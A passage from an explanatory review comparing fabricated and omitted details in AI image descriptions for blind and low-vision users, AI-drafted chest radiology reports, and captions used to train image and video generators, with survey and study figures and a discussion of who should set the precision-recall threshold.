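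With a single description, lack of detail was the most common reason for suspicion, accounting for 13 of the 24 flags. One participant complained that a description of some medication left out the dosage and ingredients. People often notice an omission like this because they want to know something specific. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, one of whom wanted to know the colour of a lipstick and was told everything on the package except the colour. Respondents rated how often they met each kind of error in product descriptions, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Accurate captions that lacked critical information averaged 3.8, captions with extra false details 3.0 and completely invented captions 2.7.

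These ratings don't show that omissions are more common, since people can rate only what they notice. Someone who asks what a bottle contains isn't looking for a warning label, so they won't notice that the answer left it out.

Detail can also make a false description more convincing. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) had 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people rate answers from two models and from human experts. The blind and low-vision raters gave all three sources high plausibility scores, averaging 0.84 out of 1. Sighted raters who could see the images rated answers from one of the models, Gemini, as clearly less correct than the others. In interviews, blind and low-vision raters said that extensive detail made an answer seem more correct and that expressions of doubt made it seem less correct. A developer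 who relied on user ratings could therefore favour a liberal model that adds details and rarely hedges.

### Which error users would rather have

The six participants in MacLeod and colleagues' study disagreed when asked to choose between more information that was sometimes wrong and less information that was reliable. One person still wanted more information after learning how wrong some captions had been. Another preferred less, because she wanted to be confident about the photographs she shared. Preferences also depend on the task. In a small preliminary survey by Huh and colleagues, blind and low-vision people usually preferred long answers but favoured short ones for questions about a single attribute, such as the colour of a T-shirt.

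People also say they trust AI less when more is at stake. In interviews for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), one participant would not fully trust AI with medicine. When the stakes were low, participants often blamed errors on their own camera work. People's choices may differ from their general preferences, however. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 53% leaned towards human help when safety mattered most, but 45% would mostly use AI alone to read a medication label.

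The same person can have reason to fear either error. One respondent, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, had an app identify canned pears as canned peaches. If the app falsely reports peaches, he misses a dessert, but if it fails to report them, he could have an allergic reaction, so omission is the worse error for an allergen. When the user needs the name of a medicine, a confident wrong answer may be worse than none, because a user who gets no answer can ask someone else.

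Careful wording can make readers more discriminating. MacLeod and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people, in which some captions emphasised the chance of being right and others the chance of being wrong. Emphasising possible error lowered helpfulness ratings from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5 for captions that did not fit the tweet, and raised them from 3.8 to 4.0 for captions that did. But a caption can fit the tweet and still be false, like one that matched a tweet about wildlife but described two otters as a bear.

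An abstention is easier for a user to act on. When the app in Hong and Kacorri's study said "Don't know", participants most often turned the object to show another side. Huh and colleagues found that instructing LLaVA to abstain when necessary raised its abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 14% to 74%. The published figures imply that its abstention rate on answerable questions also rose, from about 2% to 20%. Some abstentions counted as correct may also have been unnecessary, because human experts answered 99 of the 230 questions labelled unanswerable.

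### Radiology reports

A radiologist editing a drafted report can check every statement against the image. Recent evaluations count false and omitted findings separately. *CRIMSON* (2026), a scoring method for chest reports, compares a draft with a reference report and counts false findings, missing findings and findings with wrong details. It also considers consequences: for a lung nodule smaller than 6 mm, a size error counts as significant only if the error exceeds 2 mm. *RadReason* (2025) uses six error categories, including separate ones for false findings and omissions. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) defines significant errors as those that "meaningfully alter, mislead, or distort clinical decision-making".

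Radiologists do not seem to consider false findings milder than other errors. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked errors in reports with deliberately inserted mistakes, all intended to be clinically significant. They graded 71% of the false findings insignificant, and the paper concludes that an added finding is often benign. However, they graded only 29% of all the errors significant, which implies that the other errors were also insignificant about 71% of the time. Those other errors include mistakes about location and certainty, so omissions alone could still be worse.

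The severity of an omission depends on what is missing. Two radiologists reviewed drafts for *TransXplainRRG* (2026) and found that some left out medical devices, masses, nodules or fractures. They classed omissions of clinically important devices as a potential risk. They saw unsupported findings in only a few cases.

False findings can also cause physical harm. *Navigating the Spectrum* explains that a falsely reported lung nodule may expose a patient to radiation from an unnecessary CT scan, and a falsely reported pneumothorax (collapsed lung) may in the worst case lead to an unnecessary chest tube. One model can make both kinds of error. In cases from *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, MedVersa reported a pneumothorax that one patient did not have and missed signs of lung congestion in another.

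The largest recent comparison suggests that AI drafts are close to radiologists' own reports. Evaluators made 8,580 ratings of each kind of chest report, according to a 2026 systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*.

| | AI report | Radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|
| False findings | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| Missed findings | 18.5% | 17.8% |
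| Acceptable report | 70.5% | 73.3% |

Missed findings were more common than false ones in both kinds of report. The 0.7-point difference in missed findings is only slightly larger than its standard error would be if the ratings were independent. The ratings were not independent because evaluators rated the same cases repeatedly. The 11.3% is less certain than the other figures because the count printed beside it does not match it.

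Earlier models did worse on a different measure. In one evaluation described in *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, AI reports averaged 0.29 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.10 in the original reports. In another, the model Med-PaLM-M omitted 0.12 to 0.13 findings per report.

Errors in the reference reports complicate these comparisons. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found 117 errors in 800 routine reports, most often omissions. If a reference report omits a real nodule, scoring a draft against that report will count a correct mention of the nodule as a fabrication.

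### Whether a radiologist notices

A reader who can check a claim may still not reject it when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that they believed came from an AI system. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some with false AI marks.

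| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with a correct → wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI → with a false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63% → 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60% → 47% |
| High | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63% → 63% |

Experience protected readers completely in the brain-scan experiment but only partly in the mammogram experiment. Each brain-scan figure comes from just 30 readings, so the study could have missed a small effect on the most experienced readers.

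Neither result shows how readers respond to a draft that leaves out a finding. An omission should be harder to notice than a false statement, because nothing in the draft directs the radiologist to the relevant part of the image. Longer drafts may make this worse. In the emergency-department comparison, the median report length was 5 words for radiologists and 275 for MedGemma. A radiologist could spend a long time checking true but unimportant statements and still not notice what is missing.

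One remedy is for the radiologist to read the image before seeing the draft. Another is to highlight regions of the image that may contain a finding the draft does not mention, adapting the method that Bedi and colleagues used for medical summaries. The radiologist could then check those regions for omissions, but would have more false alarms to dismiss.

### Captions for training other models

Developers train image and video generators on huge numbers of captions, most of which nobody reads, so people are unlikely to notice a fabrication or omission until it affects what the trained model produces. Software can check a false claim against the image, but to find an omission it needs some other account of what the image contains.

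Fuller captions can improve an image generator even if they contain some errors. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) found that training on machine-written captions produced better generators than training on the text that accompanied the images online, which could be as uninformative as "spice it up". The paper attributes part of the gain to the additional information the captions gave about each image.

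But when captions are equally flawed, false detail does more damage than missing detail. *Precision or Recall?* (Cheng, Patel and Yang, 2024) found that caption precision and recall both affected how well image generators followed instructions, but that precision mattered more. *Moving Alphabet* (2026) isolated the effect more cleanly by training 35 text-to-video models on the same videos of moving letters, with caption precision and recall each varying from 100% down to 30%. For the same total damage to the captions, the models did better on colour, direction, size and speed when precision was higher than recall. Low recall made the videos look worse, but low precision also made the models get the requested attributes wrong.

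A likely reason is that a caption calling a blue letter red trains the model to associate "red" with blue, while a caption that omits the colour leaves the model to learn it from other examples. The finding matters for real captions because their fabrications mainly concern colour, position, number and specific features, according to *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024). Methods that reduce only fabricated objects would leave most of these fabrications in place.

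Despite these results, the most cautious captions may not always be the best choice, because steering rarely exchanges precision and recall at an equal rate. In the MSCOCO captions that Mañas and colleagues generated, with precision as 1 − CHAIR-i, raising w from 0 to 0.25 lost 0.2 points of recall for each point of precision gained, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 lost 3.1. The first change is worthwhile if precision matters more than recall, but the second is worthwhile only if a point of precision matters more than three times as much as a point of recall. Conversely, replacing an almost empty web caption with a full and mostly accurate one gains a lot of recall and adds few errors. The right exchange rate may differ between photographs, moving letters and models that describe images.

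### Who should set the balance

A developer usually sets the threshold, but the errors affect the blind user who relies on the description. When Facebook introduced automatic photo descriptions in 2016, it used about 100 concepts that its software could detect with a precision of at least 0.8. Each description began with "Image may contain", and the software could name at least one concept in more than half of all photos. Including a concept that only just reached that precision meant treating a false mention as at most four times as bad as an omission.

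Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021) describes a version of its software that recognizes more than 1,200 concepts. Screen-reader users had said accuracy mattered most, so the company left out concepts the software could not identify reliably. Users also wanted more information about photos from friends and family than about other photos. The company made short descriptions the default and offered more detail on request.

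The harm from each error depends on the person and the task, which is a good reason to give users some control. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend letting people choose how detailed descriptions are. *AI and Accessibility* (2019) argues that a system may need much more confidence to label a scene for a blind pedestrian than to label a picture for a sighted person using a search engine. But a length setting is not enough, because a short description can include a risky guess that a longer one, limited to almost certain details, would leave out. Users need a separate setting for how confident the model must be, similar to the weight w in reward-guided generation.

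Users can't tell from experience alone how readily a model should report uncertain details. If they make it report more, they will immediately notice the extra information but often miss the extra fabrications. The developer should therefore measure the fabrication and omission rates at each setting, share them with users, and apply stricter limits to tasks such as reading medication labels.

In radiology, the patient bears most of the harm but has no practical way to choose a threshold for a draft. Clinicians and hospitals are better placed to choose one. The threshold can differ for each finding, because missing a pneumothorax is much more serious than missing a minor abnormality. They also need to account for the time radiologists spend checking drafts.

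A developer who trains a generator on captions can measure the effects of each error directly by training small models on more liberal and more cautious captions and comparing the results. The developer can also postpone the choice by storing a liberal caption with a confidence score for each claim. They can remove doubtful claims later, but would have to caption the images again to recover details that a cautious model left out.
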